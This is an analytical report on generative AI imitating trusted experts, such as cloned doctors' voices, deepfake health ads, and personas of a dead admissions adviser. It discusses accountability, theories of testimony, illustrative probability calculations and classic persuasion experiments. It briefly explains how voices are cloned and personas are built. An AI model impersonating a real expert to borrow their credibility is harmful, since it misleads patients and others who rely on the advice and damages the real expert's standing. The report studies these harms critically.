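# When AI Speaks as a Trusted Expert: Borrowed Credibility, Accountability and Disclosure

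## What an expert's name, voice and style add to a message

Borrowed credibility is the trust a message gains from the name, voice, face or prose style of a person who neither made nor approved it. Forged letters and invented testimonials are old examples. Generative AI, software that produces new text, sound or images on request, has made the practice much cheaper and extended it from fixed statements to conversation. A chatbot can answer questions in the manner of a particular doctor or lawyer who was never asked them and has never seen the answers. The audience may give those answers the trust that the real expert earned over a career.

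### One paragraph of advice, five speakers

In an invented example, a paragraph of heart-health advice for people over sixty recommends a half-hour walk each day, less salt, and a low-dose aspirin every morning. The aspirin advice is a mistake, because for many older people who have never had heart trouble, the risk of bleeding outweighs the benefit. The paragraph reaches the public in five versions, all containing the mistake. Three of them feature Dr. Ruth Varga, an invented cardiologist who works in a hospital and writes a popular newspaper column.

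| Version | What the audience may infer | Who answers for the aspirin error |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Unsigned | Little beyond what the text and the website suggest | The website's owner, if readers can find one |
| (b) From "a cardiologist" | The writer has medical training | The publisher; readers have no name to look up, and there may be no cardiologist |
| (c) In Dr. Varga's prose style, without her name | Readers of her column may think she wrote it; other readers infer nothing extra | Whoever produced and published the text |
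| (d) In her cloned voice | She spoke these words and believes them | Whoever made the recording, if anyone can trace them; if she licensed her voice, the terms of the licence matter |
| (e) In her own signed article | She stands behind the advice and will defend it | Dr. Varga, along with her publisher |

The signed article and the cloned voice may earn much the same trust, but Dr. Varga has taken responsibility only for the article. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' authorship rules, *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, require an author to give final approval to the published version and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. A reader who spots the aspirin error can write to Dr. Varga, and her journal can require a correction. She never approved the cloned recording or agreed to be accountable for it, but Axios, in *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes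 problem* (2026), reported a warning that doctors could face lawsuits when patients are harmed by following advice the real physician never gave.

### Cues, credibility and endorsement

A source cue is anything in a message that indicates to the audience, accurately or not, who is speaking, such as a name, a title, a voice, a face or a way of writing. One study of online health articles, *When Visual Consistency Persuades*, counted a health-related source cue whenever the displayed author name contained one, whether or not the author held that profession. This is sensible because readers see the displayed name before they click.

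Source credibility is how expert and how trustworthy an audience takes a speaker to be, a definition that goes back to Carl Hovland's group at Yale in the early 1950s. The two can differ, as when a cardiologist on a drug company's payroll strikes people as highly expert but not very trustworthy. Cao, Hashim and Abdul Rahman (2026), in *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media*, pooled 18 experimental studies with 14,188 participants and found that credibility cues raised ratings by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. That figure includes social cues such as likes and shares as well as source cues, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a name. It also measures how credible people rate advice rather than reliance, which means acting on it.

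An implied endorsement is the impression that a person stands behind a claim, given without that person saying so. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, gives examples in its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). In one, a famous racing driver appears in a commercial and talks about the smooth ride and long life of a brand of tires. The FTC counts this as an endorsement even though the driver never claims to hold these views personally, because many viewers will assume the driver believes them. A well-known golfer shown hitting a brand's golf balls also endorses the brand, even without speaking. By contrast, an actor who only describes how an exercise machine works and what it costs, with no sign of a personal view, does not endorse it. Because the test is what consumers are likely to believe, a message in Dr.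 Varga's cloned voice can be an endorsement without the words "I recommend".

Accountability here means being identifiable, open to challenge and liable to lose something if the claim proves wrong. *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship* (O'Driscoll and McGreal, 2026) describes the sociologist Erving Goffman's division of the speaker into three roles, which helps identify who is accountable. The animator physically produces the utterance, the author chooses the words, and the principal is the party whose position the words express and who answers for them. In ordinary talk, one person fills all three roles. In the cloned recording, speech software is the animator and an unknown person or language model is the author. Listeners assume that Dr. Varga is the principal, but she never accepted that role.

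"Borrowed" refers to that misplaced role. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the medical literature, reports a narrower term from the researcher Malkoç, "embodied authority transfer", for the use of real clinicians' faces and voices. Credibility can be borrowed even when the message is true. Without the aspirin line, the recording would give sound advice but would still draw on trust that Dr. Varga had not agreed to lend. The version from "a cardiologist" draws on the standing of the whole profession rather than borrowing from her or anyone else in particular.

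### How software imitates an expert

The simplest way to make a language model write as an expert is to put an instruction before the conversation, which either a developer or a user can do. The instruction may set a generic expert role, meaning an unnamed professional, or call for named-expert imitation, meaning output in the voice, likeness, style or first person of a particular real expert. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested the first kind by telling models they were "a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience". Models imitate people best when those people appear often in the training data, as Bukingolts (2025) explains in *Mimetic AI Systems*, but a user can also supply a sample from someone who doesn't appear there. Pasting a few of Dr. Varga's columns into a chat window might be enough to produce the version in her prose style.

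With retrieval, the software fetches records of the expert's work and gives them to the model along with the user's question. *From Static Repositories to Agentic Knowledge Webs* (2026) describes this arrangement in ResearchTwin, a tool that answers questions about a scientist's output. The tool's instruction describes the model as "a digital twin representing researcher", followed by the researcher's name. For each query, the software gathers material that includes publication lists, citation counts and descriptions of code and datasets. This helps the model name the right papers, but the model still has to make up how the researcher would judge a question that those papers leave open.

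Fine-tuning changes an existing model's internal settings by training it further on the expert's words, so that its answers sound more like that person. *His Name, Their Judgment* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines both approaches in the case of Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese adviser on university admissions who died in March 2026. Some developers wrote persona instructions from his books, interviews and speeches, while others described fine-tuning a model on transcripts of his broadcasts. Both groups called the result "distillation". One user found that the answers differed from the published demonstrations and attributed this partly to the underlying model, so quite different advice can appear under the same name.

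To clone a voice, a user needs only a short recording of the person and a script. In one common design, the software reduces the recording to a numerical description of the voice, then generates speech from the script to match it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes an openly released model that works from three seconds of speech. In *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) describe another released model, which runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone and can represent a speaker's voice in 192 numbers. In an automatic comparison with the speaker's sample, its clones scored 81.2 out of 100 for similarity, while a second, genuine recording of the same speaker scored 73.8. The developers had tuned the model partly on that comparison tool, which inflates the clones' score, and a software score can't replace human listeners' judgments.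 Even so, a voice is now weak evidence that its owner spoke, and cloning it adds none of the owner's knowledge to the message.

Software can swap one face for another in a video, animate a still photograph or invent a person outright. *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* uses the term "deepfakes" for video, images or audio in which deep neural networks have altered a person's face or voice. Deepfakes often start from real material. Fact-checkers at Full Fact found that the supplement advertisements covered in eWeek's *AI Deepfakes of Real Doctors Flood Social Media With Health Misinformation* used altered footage of real medical experts.

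### Fraud, unauthorised products, authorised replicas and the dead

The same technique can produce both acceptable and unacceptable imitations of a person. Tech Policy Press, an online publication, describes systems trained on one person's data that are used for extortion and impersonation, but also for teaching with simulated historical figures and comforting the bereaved. Asking how an imitation was made is therefore less helpful than asking whether the person agreed, whether the maker wants to fool the audience, and whether the person can still object.

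In fraud, the maker wants the audience to believe that the expert is really speaking, and usually stays anonymous. Deepfakes of doctors selling treatments on social media are one example. The recording of Dr. Varga's cloned voice would be another if it ended with a link to buy pills from a seller with no address.

An unauthorised product comes from a company that anyone can identify, and the company may openly state that AI wrote the output. The case that drew most attention was Grammarly's Expert Review, which attached real experts' names to AI-written feedback. Users of such a product may know that Dr. Varga didn't write the answer and still suppose that she takes part, or that she would give the same answer. *AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026), a set of policy principles drafted by the American Medical Association (AMA), would prohibit content that "falsely conveys the physician's endorsement,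 authorship or medical judgment" without the physician's informed consent, if it would probably deceive a sensible person making a decision about their health. The phrase about medical judgment matters most for products, because a company can disclaim endorsement and authorship in its small print and still sell the impression that the answers reflect the physician's judgment.

An authorised digital replica requires the expert's agreement. A digital replica is an avatar or synthetic voice built to look or sound like a particular person; the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) uses the term for realistic digital copies of an individual. A hospital might want one of Dr. Varga to explain procedures to patients. For such uses, the AMA asks for explicit, revocable consent, given separately from any employment contract or general terms of service, that specifies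 how and where the identity will appear, for what purpose and for how long.

An expert who consents to a replica has not necessarily approved each sentence it produces. If Dr. Varga checks the script, she is its principal, whatever software delivers it. If the avatar composes its own replies, she has agreed to the system but has never seen the line about aspirin, so an authorised replica can also borrow credibility. McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced the idea of a "mimetic model", which acts as a specific individual would. *Mimetic Models* (2022) compares it with a legal proxy or power of attorney, by which one person lets another decide on their behalf. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because a human proxy can hesitate, telephone the person, and answer afterwards for a bad decision.

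When an expert has died, nobody can call to check whether they agree with the advice given in their name. Shi and DiFranzo analysed 115 posts about the AI personas of Zhang on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, including one written only sixteen days after his death. Admissions rules and job markets change every year, so a persona that repeats his old advice becomes outdated. Whoever updates it decides what he now appears to recommend. One developer proposed collecting other people's experiences, rewriting them in Zhang's style and training the model on them. A seller advertised personal consultations with Zhang at home, but the service covered only installing the software.

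Relatives or an estate can sometimes permit or stop this kind of use. The Prindle Institute's *What Should We Do About AI Identity Theft?* recounts how the makers of an AI comedy special imitating the late George Carlin took it down after his estate sued. An heir's permission may settle who can use a dead person's name, but it can't establish what that person would have thought of this year's admissions rules or a new heart drug.

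### Style, parody, quotation and ghostwriting

Writing like someone is different from claiming to be that person. Bukingolts uses the example of asking a model to write in Hemingway's style, and few readers would think Hemingway had approved the result. The law firm Schwabe, summarising the Copyright Office's report, notes that the proposed federal right against unauthorised replicas should not cover artistic style. This makes sense because Dr. Varga does not own short sentences or a dry joke about salt, and younger medical writers learn by copying such things.

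But style can also indicate who a message comes from, at least to people who know it. A website that runs the imitation of her column under the heading "From our heart specialist" comes close to claiming her identity without printing her name. The FTC's definition of endorsement could cover this, since it includes "other identifying personal characteristics" as well as name and likeness. A fixed rule is hard to write because how much a style conveys depends on the audience.

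Parody works only if the audience recognises the target and understands that the target is not speaking. The FTC reasons similarly that a commercial in which two unidentified shoppers praise a detergent contains no endorsement, because the scene is obviously fictional. A comic video of Dr. Varga prescribing bacon would be harmless on a comedy channel, but it might do harm if someone cut it to ten seconds and reposted it without its title.

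A quotation uses words the person really produced, so others can check it against the original, but it can still mislead. In another of the FTC's examples, a film critic's review becomes an endorsement once the producer excerpts it in an advertisement, and the advertisement is deceptive if the excerpt distorts the review. Personas that use retrieval make this harder to police. A model could reproduce a true sentence from one of Dr. Varga's papers and follow it with a conclusion about a drug she has never studied, and the real quotation would make the invented conclusion more credible.

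Ghostwriting is often not the worst misuse of an expert's name, even though the named speaker did not write the words. O'Driscoll and McGreal illustrate this with a politician who uses a speechwriter. The politician adopts the text and answers for it, and so remains the principal. By the same reasoning, Dr. Varga could have an AI model draft her article, strike out the aspirin line herself, and sign the rest, and the article's credibility would be her own. The ICMJE would want her to disclose the AI model's help, and it bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy. Its criteria would also exclude a cardiologist who signed a drug company's draft unread. She would have fully consented to the use of her name, but no one with her training would have checked the aspirin line.

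## Theory: why accountability gives an endorsement its weight

Most readers of Dr. Varga's column haven't read the aspirin trials, and many couldn't judge them if they did. They have only her word for what she writes about aspirin, and philosophers disagree about why anyone's word should count as a reason to believe something.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares two people who tell you that your favorite team won last night. One is a friend you know to be a highly reliable sports reporter, and you are clearly justified in believing her. The other is a stranger. Philosophers called reductionists hold that you need some independent reason to trust the stranger, while their opponents think you may believe people unless you have grounds for doubt. An expert with a good record is like the friend, so both camps can accept her word. She is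 much more likely to recommend a treatment that works than one that doesn't, and her audience has some reason to think so.

### Competence, honesty and vigilance

A thermometer's reading is evidence in a similar way, but people, unlike thermometers, can profit from giving false information. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) therefore holds that a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, which roughly matches the expertise and trustworthiness that make up source credibility. Both vary with the situation. In one of the paper's examples, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

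"Epistemic Vigilance" gives that name to the mental mechanisms that protect people against misinformation. It compares them to walking through a crowd, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but also watch where they are going. In the research it reviews, even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before. Adults, even trained ones, are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's manner. They also judge faces very fast. Willis and Todorov showed people faces for a tenth of a second, and their ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.73 with ratings people gave without a time limit. The correlation shows that the ratings are stable, but they may still be wrong.

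A deepfake of Dr. Varga passes both kinds of check. Her face and manner satisfy a quick inspection, and her name reminds viewers of a record of good advice that has nothing to do with the new message. Many viewers will know that record only by hearsay. Sperber and colleagues point out that reputations often spread among people who can't assess them, and can grow well beyond the opinion anyone would form from direct experience. Viewers may therefore trust the imitation more than the expert's actual record would justify.

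Audiences can also examine the message itself. When readers can follow a column's argument, the author's name adds little to its power to persuade. The name matters most when they can't follow the argument, and they then tend to rely on signs that the writer understood it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes research on "mental proofs", the cues from which people infer that someone understands a subject and is sincere. A well-built argument is one such cue, and generative AI can now produce one for any claim. Readers who can no longer judge competence from the prose have more reason to ask who is accountable for it.

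### Giving one's word

Some philosophers hold an assurance view of testimony, on which a speaker who tells someone something gives her word, and that act, rather than any evidence it provides, is the reason for belief. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. He argues that a speaker who tells someone something openly assumes responsibility for its truth, and that this makes her utterance a reason to believe it. Whether the reason is a good one depends on conditions including her knowledge and reliability, so a sincere assurance about aspirin from someone who knows no medicine is a weak reason to believe it.

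Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, separates telling someone something from merely asserting it in their hearing. For example, Stephen wants Anna to realise that she was cruel to her mother. If he tells her so, she can demand that he justify it. If he muses aloud as though to himself, she learns what he thinks but gains no such right. A speaker can also withdraw the invitation to trust by saying "don't take my word for it" and naming a book to consult. The speaker has still made the claim, but the listener now has to rely on the book. A speaker who tells takes part of the responsibility for the listener's belief "onto my own shoulders", as Hinchman puts it, and has misled the listener if the speaker can't give a reason when challenged.

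The recording in Dr. Varga's cloned voice sounds exactly as if she were telling the listener something, although she has invited nobody to trust it. Defenders of the assurance view add that a listener who is challenged about what they were told can refer the challenger to the speaker. Here, a listener who says "Dr. Varga told me" refers the challenger to a woman who has never heard the recording.

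The assurance view has critics. Moran argued that if we treat speech purely as evidence, we should distrust it, because speakers produce it deliberately to make us believe things. *On the alleged perversity of the evidential view of testimony* replies that this is no reason to treat speech as weaker evidence. The critics seem right at least about bystanders. Someone who overhears Dr. Varga warning a patient about aspirin learns about as much as the patient does, although Dr. Varga has promised the bystander nothing.

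But the evidential view doesn't support imitating an expert either. The bystander learns something from Dr. Varga's words because she chose them knowing that the patient could hold her to them. If nobody made that choice, the overheard words lose much of their value as evidence too.

### What a speaker stands to lose

Responsibility for a claim makes a speaker's word better evidence by giving her an incentive to be accurate. Sperber and colleagues observe that misinforming people one deals with repeatedly may bring a quick advantage, but it damages one's reputation and can be harmful in the long run. Sperber's *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (2013) defends the stronger claim that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of their hearers' vigilance, which the philosopher Kourken Michaelian had questioned. *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, by Vullioud, Clément and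 colleagues, defines a committed speaker as one who is willing to accept a loss, direct or reputational, if her message turns out to be unreliable. It suggests that misplaced confidence backfires because expressing confidence increases the speaker's commitment.

A short calculation shows how such a cost filters claims. All the numbers in it, and in the calculations that follow, are illustrative. Suppose a speaker gains *b* if she endorses a claim that proves right, loses *L* if it proves wrong, and gets nothing if she stays silent. If her confidence in the claim is *p*, endorsing it brings her on average

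*pb* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(*b* + *L*). With *b* = 1 and *L* = 9, the threshold is 0.9, so she endorses only claims she is more than 90% sure of. With *L* = 1, it falls to 0.5. With *L* = 0, it falls to 0, and she expects to gain from endorsing any claim that has even the slightest chance of being right.

The potential loss discourages a speaker from endorsing claims she doubts, but she can still be wrong about claims she is confident in. An overconfident quack with a great deal to lose will still endorse nonsense. Medical training matters because it brings a doctor's confidence closer to the facts, while accountability stops her from speaking when her confidence is low. Many doctors would also hold back out of concern for their patients, which the calculation leaves out.

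Some evidence suggests that the loss is larger than the gain, and any *L* larger than *b* puts the threshold above one half. *Why do so few people share fake news?* (Altay, Hacquin and Mercier, 2022) found, in four experiments with 3,656 participants, that one fake story among real ones reduced trust in a source more than one real story among fake ones increased it. But the participants were judging news outlets and people who share stories, so the result doesn't give the size of *L* for a cardiologist.

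Concern for reputation can also help false claims spread. *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback* (Asako, Kamijo and colleagues, 2026) models people who share stories and receive likes or negative comments. In the model, people with unreliable sources learn from feedback to stop sharing, but fake news spreads more when senders care about their reputation than when they care about accuracy. An expert whose followers reward bold claims may gain *b* whether or not the claims are true. The filter works only if her audience eventually finds out who was right and cares about it.

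Imitation breaks the filter because the seller behind a deepfake earns money from each sale, whether or not the pills work, and has little to lose if nobody can trace him. Dr. Varga still loses reputation, but she had no part in deciding what to endorse, so penalizing her can't make the seller more careful.

### Whom the audience holds responsible

A speaker loses her reputation only if people hold her responsible. Communicative responsibility theory, which the communication researcher R. Kelly Aune proposed in 1998, concerns how people assign responsibility in a conversation. Its main idea, as Gilbert (2012) explains in *I Never Said That!*, is that the person who knows most about the topic usually carries most of the responsibility for making sure the other understands, and so should be explicit to leave the listener less to work out.

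Aune and colleagues tested the theory in two small studies in 2005. In the first, 94 students used a map to give directions to an imaginary student from either their own university or one in South Africa. Those addressing the South African student felt more responsible and gave more explicit, more repetitive directions. In the second, 35 people read about conversations in which one person questioned another closely. They assigned more responsibility to one of the speakers when the questions suited the relationship, such as those of an anthropologist collecting data, than when the questions came from a suspicious girlfriend. Outsiders, then, take account of people's roles when they decide who is responsible.

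On this theory, because a doctor knows far more than her patient, the patient expects her to do most of the work in a consultation and has little reason to examine each sentence. An AI that imitates a doctor gets the same lack of scrutiny.

However, being responsible for making a message understood does not by itself make a communicator responsible for its accuracy. In an experiment with 167 students, Gilbert tested whether the responsibility readers assigned was related to the kind of deceptive message, such as outright falsehood or omission. He found little or no connection with the message types he had written, although readers' ratings of how far a message manipulated information were related to the responsibility they assigned. Wang, Wu and Ni (2026), in *The detachment of responsibility*, extend the theory to cover a message's accuracy and consequences, and measured this wider responsibility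 in an experiment with a doctor's avatar. They argue that audiences hold a communicator responsible only if they think it understands the relevant social norms and can act on its own initiative. Listeners who mistake Dr. Varga's cloned voice for the real one will presumably hold her fully responsible, while those who recognise the clone may be unsure whom to blame.

### How far an endorsement should move belief

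An endorsement's value to a listener depends on how often the speaker would have given it if the claim were false. Suppose 1,000 medical claims circulate, half of them true, and listeners can't tell which. Dr. Varga endorses 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, while an imitation endorses 90% of both. In the last row of the table, Dr. Varga and the imitation each consider half of the claims, and listeners can't tell the two speakers apart.

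| Who endorses | True claims endorsed | False claims endorsed | Share of endorsed claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Varga | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% |
| The imitation | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 50% |
| Each handles half, and listeners can't tell which | 450 of 500 | 250 of 500 | about 64% |

Dr. Varga's endorsement raises a listener's confidence in a claim from 50% to 90%. This fits the earlier threshold, since a speaker who endorses a claim only when she is more than 90% sure, and whose confidence is accurate, will be right at least nine times in ten. The imitation's endorsement leaves the listener at 50%, because the imitation is just as likely to endorse a false claim as a true one. This would be so at any rate of endorsement, including 20% of all claims.

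The mixed case is the one that harms Dr. Varga, because even when she really is speaking, a listener who can't verify it should be only about 64% confident that the claim is true. The imitation accounts for 450 of the 700 endorsements in that row because it approves nearly everything, while she rejects many claims. If half of the endorsements people hear were fake, the listener's confidence should be 70%.

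### The cost to experts and their audiences

A patient might sensibly decide to change his medication only when he is at least 80% sure that he should. Before the imitations appeared, Dr. Varga's advice made him 90% sure. Now it makes him only 64% sure, so he ignores a warning that she gave in good faith and got right. To reach 90% again, he would need several experts to agree, each judging independently and each as likely to be an imitation as not. Three would make him about 85% sure and four about 91%, so he now needs four apparent cardiologists to be as sure as one used to make him. Four reposts of the same video won't help, because they all depend on a single source.

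Listeners who have never heard of voice cloning still give every endorsement 90% confidence, including the imitation's, half of whose claims are false. Teaching them to be suspicious of everything protects them from the fakes but also makes them distrust genuine warnings. A way to tell the two apart, such as a hospital website that lists Dr. Varga's real recordings, would help them more, because listeners discount only the endorsements they can't check.

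Imitations can also weaken a real expert's incentive to be careful. Once fakes are common, she can disown a mistake by saying that the recording was fake. If this worked half the time, her expected loss from an error would fall from 9 to 4.5. Her threshold would fall from 0.9 to about 0.82, so she could endorse claims that she would previously have left alone. Even if a doctor is too scrupulous to do this, her audience can't be sure of that.

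### An imitation that is faithful to the expert's work

All this assumes that the persona was built without regard for truth, and many aren't. A developer who gives a model everything Dr. Varga has published may get answers that mostly match her views, and her views are mostly right. People learn from experts' books without meeting the experts, and from librarians' summaries of those books, so they can presumably learn from software that summarises them too.

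The objection is correct, as the same arithmetic shows. Suppose the persona endorses 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Out of the 1,000 claims, it endorses 350 true ones and 200 false ones, so an endorsement raises belief from 50% to about 64%. (The match with the mixed case is a coincidence.) Tests of fidelity would have to establish how close real systems come to such rates. The theory allows for a persona that matches Dr. Varga's own rates of 90% and 10%, and on the evidential view its answers would deserve as much belief as hers.

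Someone would have to establish those rates, though, by testing the persona on claims already known to be true or false. Dr. Varga's reputation can't substitute for the persona's own record on those tests. A listener who hears her voice will probably give the persona's answer the 90% confidence that her own word warrants, when the persona's answer warrants 64%. The gap of 26 percentage points is borrowed credibility, even though the persona is informative. The persona's information also depends on her past accountability, since she wrote those papers knowing that reviewers and colleagues would hold her to them.

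The persona also can't revise its views as she can. If she recommended daily aspirin in dozens of columns twenty years ago, then changed her mind and said so in two, a model that draws on the whole archive may well repeat the older advice. Its errors would then be concentrated on questions where medical opinion has changed, so the average of 64% could come from excellent answers on settled questions and worse-than-chance answers on aspirin. She can also read next month's trial and reconsider, but the persona goes out of date, as the personas of Zhang Xuefeng do.

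An expert's refusals are hard for an AI persona to copy. A cardiologist may say that a question is outside her field, or that she won't advise on aspirin without knowing whether the patient has had an ulcer. In refusing, she applies her threshold for giving an endorsement, which is part of what makes her endorsements informative. Her published work contains few of these refusals, because experts rarely publish the questions they declined to answer. A developer can instruct the persona to decline when it lacks information, but then the developer sets the threshold, and a company that charges per answer has a reason to set it low.

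Dr. Varga and her publisher also answer for her signed advice, whereas a patient harmed by the persona's advice can at best seek redress from the operator, the company that deploys it. If the operator exposed itself to a real loss, for instance by promising compensation for bad advice, the persona's answers would carry some weight of their own. But that weight would come from the company's commitment, and Dr. Varga's name would add only what her archive adds. On Hinchman's distinction, the persona's user is like someone who overhears Dr. Varga. He may learn what she thought about patients in general, but he has no right to demand that she justify the advice he received about himself.

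## Persuasion experiments: how much a speaker's standing changes minds

In the illustrative calculation, an endorsement from Dr. Varga should raise a listener's confidence in a claim from 50% to 90%. Since the mid-20th century, psychologists have measured how much weight real audiences give to a speaker's name, usually by keeping the message the same and changing the name attached to it.

### The same article under two names

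Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students at Yale a booklet of four short articles on current controversies, with an author or periodical named at the end of each. Each article had two versions that drew opposite conclusions from much the same facts. Either version could name a source the students trusted or one they distrusted, so no source was tied to one side of the argument.

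The researchers tried to hide their purpose. Five days before handing out the booklets, they gave the students what looked like a general opinion survey, with the important questions scattered among unrelated ones. The survey also asked how trustworthy the students found various sources. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was trusted by 94% of them, and *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper, by 1%. The senior experimenter then appeared as a guest lecturer, handed out the booklets and asked for opinions again. Only 61 students attended every session, which left 244 readings for the main analysis. The table gives the percentage of readings after which a student moved towards the article's position, minus the percentage after which a student moved away.

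| Topic | Trusted source | Net change | Distrusted source | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling antihistamines without a prescription | *New England Journal of Biology and Medicine* | 22.6% | A mass-circulation picture magazine | 13.3% |
| Whether an atomic submarine was feasible | Oppenheimer | 36.0% | *Pravda* | 0.0% |
| Blame for the steel shortage | A government planning board's bulletin | 22.9% | A right-wing newspaper columnist | −3.8% |
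| The future of movie theaters | *Fortune* | 12.9% | A movie-gossip columnist | 16.7% |
| All four | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84% of quiz questions correctly after the trusted ones and 81.5% after the distrusted ones. But the source's name affected whether they accepted the conclusion. They also usually judged the same text less fair, or its conclusion less justified, when it was attributed to a distrusted source.

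Much of the overall gap comes from the submarine article, which was attributed to either Oppenheimer or *Pravda*. Without it, the gap shrinks from about 16 percentage points to about 10. On movie theaters, the gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune*, but the difference was only five net changes to four. Most readings did not change the reader's mind, even when the article carried a trusted name.

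Later work supports the general direction of the result. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) cite Pornpitakpan's 2004 review of five decades of research as evidence that people rely more on messages from high-credibility sources.

Hovland and Weiss didn't test an unsigned article, so their experiment can't show whether Oppenheimer's name raised acceptance or *Pravda*'s lowered it. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled later experiments that included messages without a source. Those messages persuaded people about as well as the same messages from credible sources. Kumkale and Albarracín presume that readers took an unnamed source to be credible.

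That presumption makes sense for a text that a researcher hands out in a classroom, but not for an advertisement for pills from an unknown seller. A cloned doctor's voice may therefore work largely by removing suspicion. If so, comparing trusted sources with distrusted ones is a better guide to its effect than comparing them with unnamed ones.

### The sleeper effect

During the Second World War, Hovland and other researchers found that an army propaganda film had changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They called this delayed increase the sleeper effect and suggested that the soldiers had at first distrusted the film, then forgotten where its message came from. Hovland and Weiss tested this by questioning their students again after four weeks. Agreement with the trusted sources had declined, while agreement with the distrusted ones had held steady or risen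 slightly. But the students could still name the distrusted sources. Hovland and Weiss concluded that a source's influence can fade once it no longer comes to mind when people think about the topic, even if they still remember the source.

*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) called the effect "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". Kumkale and Albarracín analyzed 72 data sets, in which researchers waited an average of about two and a half weeks before the first delayed test. Over that time, agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21 of a standard deviation. Agreement with messages that came with a reason for doubt, such as an untrustworthy author, rose by 0.08. People who had seen no message also drifted by 0.08, so on average the discredited messages kept their influence but didn't gain any.

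Agreement did rise later, by 0.25, under narrower conditions, when readers were able and motivated to think about a message and the reason for doubt came after it. These readers had already absorbed the arguments when the warning came. They discounted the message at first, but the effect of the arguments lasted longer than the effect of the warning, which they had thought about less.

If a viewer watches a convincing video of Dr. Varga and learns an hour later that it was fake, the correction may work that day but weaken over the following weeks. In the pooled data, notices stating that a message was false produced a later rise of 0.22, compared with 0.02 for untrustworthy sources. Those notices always came after the message, so their position may explain part of the difference. The effects are also small, and most participants were American students, typically 27 to a group.

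The decline for credible sources means that a name has the most influence soon after people hear it. A seller who puts a purchase link under the video needs viewers' trust for only a few minutes.

### Nonsense from a physicist

Articles about submarines contain arguments, so readers have something to consider besides the name. In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) used statements that contained no arguments. They generated two meaningless statements with a website that strings New Age buzzwords into grammatical sentences, and showed both to 10,195 people in 24 countries. They attributed one statement to "a scientific authority in the field of particle physics" and the other to a spiritual authority in world religions, and varied which statement went with which man.

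People rated the scientist's nonsense 0.70 points more credible than the guru's on a seven-point scale. That is about 0.4 of a standard deviation, close to the effect of 0.3 that Cao and colleagues found for credibility cues on social media. The scientist's statement got higher ratings in all 24 countries. The gap was smaller among religious participants, mainly because they rated the guru higher. Of all participants, 76% rated the scientist's statement at or above the midpoint of the scale, and 55% rated the guru's that high.

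This is weaker evidence of gullibility than it looks. The median rating was the midpoint, which many people may have chosen because they couldn't tell what the statement meant, and participants lost nothing by being wrong. Both men had invented names, and they differed in photograph, background and profession, so the experiment measures the standing of a profession together with its trappings. In this report's terms, that is closer to a generic expert role than to named-expert imitation.

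A study mentioned by Hoogeveen and colleagues found that people rated pseudo-profound nonsense as more profound when it carried a name such as Aristotle or the Dalai Lama than when it carried none. Kumkale and Albarracín, by contrast, found that a message from a credible source was no more persuasive than an unsigned one. The messages in their data averaged about 500 words and five arguments, which may explain the difference, since a name has more influence on readers who have nothing else to judge by.

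### When audiences weigh arguments and when they lean on the source

Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model is one explanation for this pattern. "Elaboration" means thinking about the issue and the arguments, and the model concerns how likely people are to do it. According to Kumkale and Albarracín, that depends first on whether someone is both willing and able to think about a message. Willingness depends largely on whether the subject affects them. Students, for example, have more reason to study a proposal to raise fees at their own university than at a distant one. Ability depends on things like prior knowledge, freedom from distraction and the chance to hear the message more than once.

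People who have both the motivation and the ability to think about a message take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. Their attitudes follow their own thoughts about the arguments, so strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones, whoever is speaking, and the change tends to last. People who lack either the motivation or the ability take a peripheral route and rely on something easier to judge, such as the speaker's credibility. On this route a credible speaker persuades more than a doubtful one, but the effect tends to wear off sooner.

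Chaiken (1980) developed a similar theory, in which people who don't examine a message closely apply simple rules, such as "doctors know about medicine." In her theory, people can use such a rule and weigh the arguments at the same time, and this is also possible in later versions of Petty and Cacioppo's model. For example, a reader can follow Dr. Varga's reasoning about salt and take her word about aspirin in the same paragraph.

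For the aspirin advice, ability matters more than motivation. A pharmacist will probably catch the mistake under any byline. A man of seventy whose brother has just had a heart attack is highly motivated and may read the paragraph five times, but it doesn't mention the risk of bleeding, and to notice that he would need to know about trials he has never heard of. He would need much the same knowledge to judge whether Dr. Varga is a good cardiologist, because the direct way to assess an expert is to check her advice. He relies instead on her title, hospital, manner and reputation. Software can copy all of these, so an imitation has the most influence over the people who most need a real expert.

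Hoogeveen and colleagues point out that when people can't work out whether a claim is plausible, it may be most rational to suspend judgment or go by what they already believe about the source.

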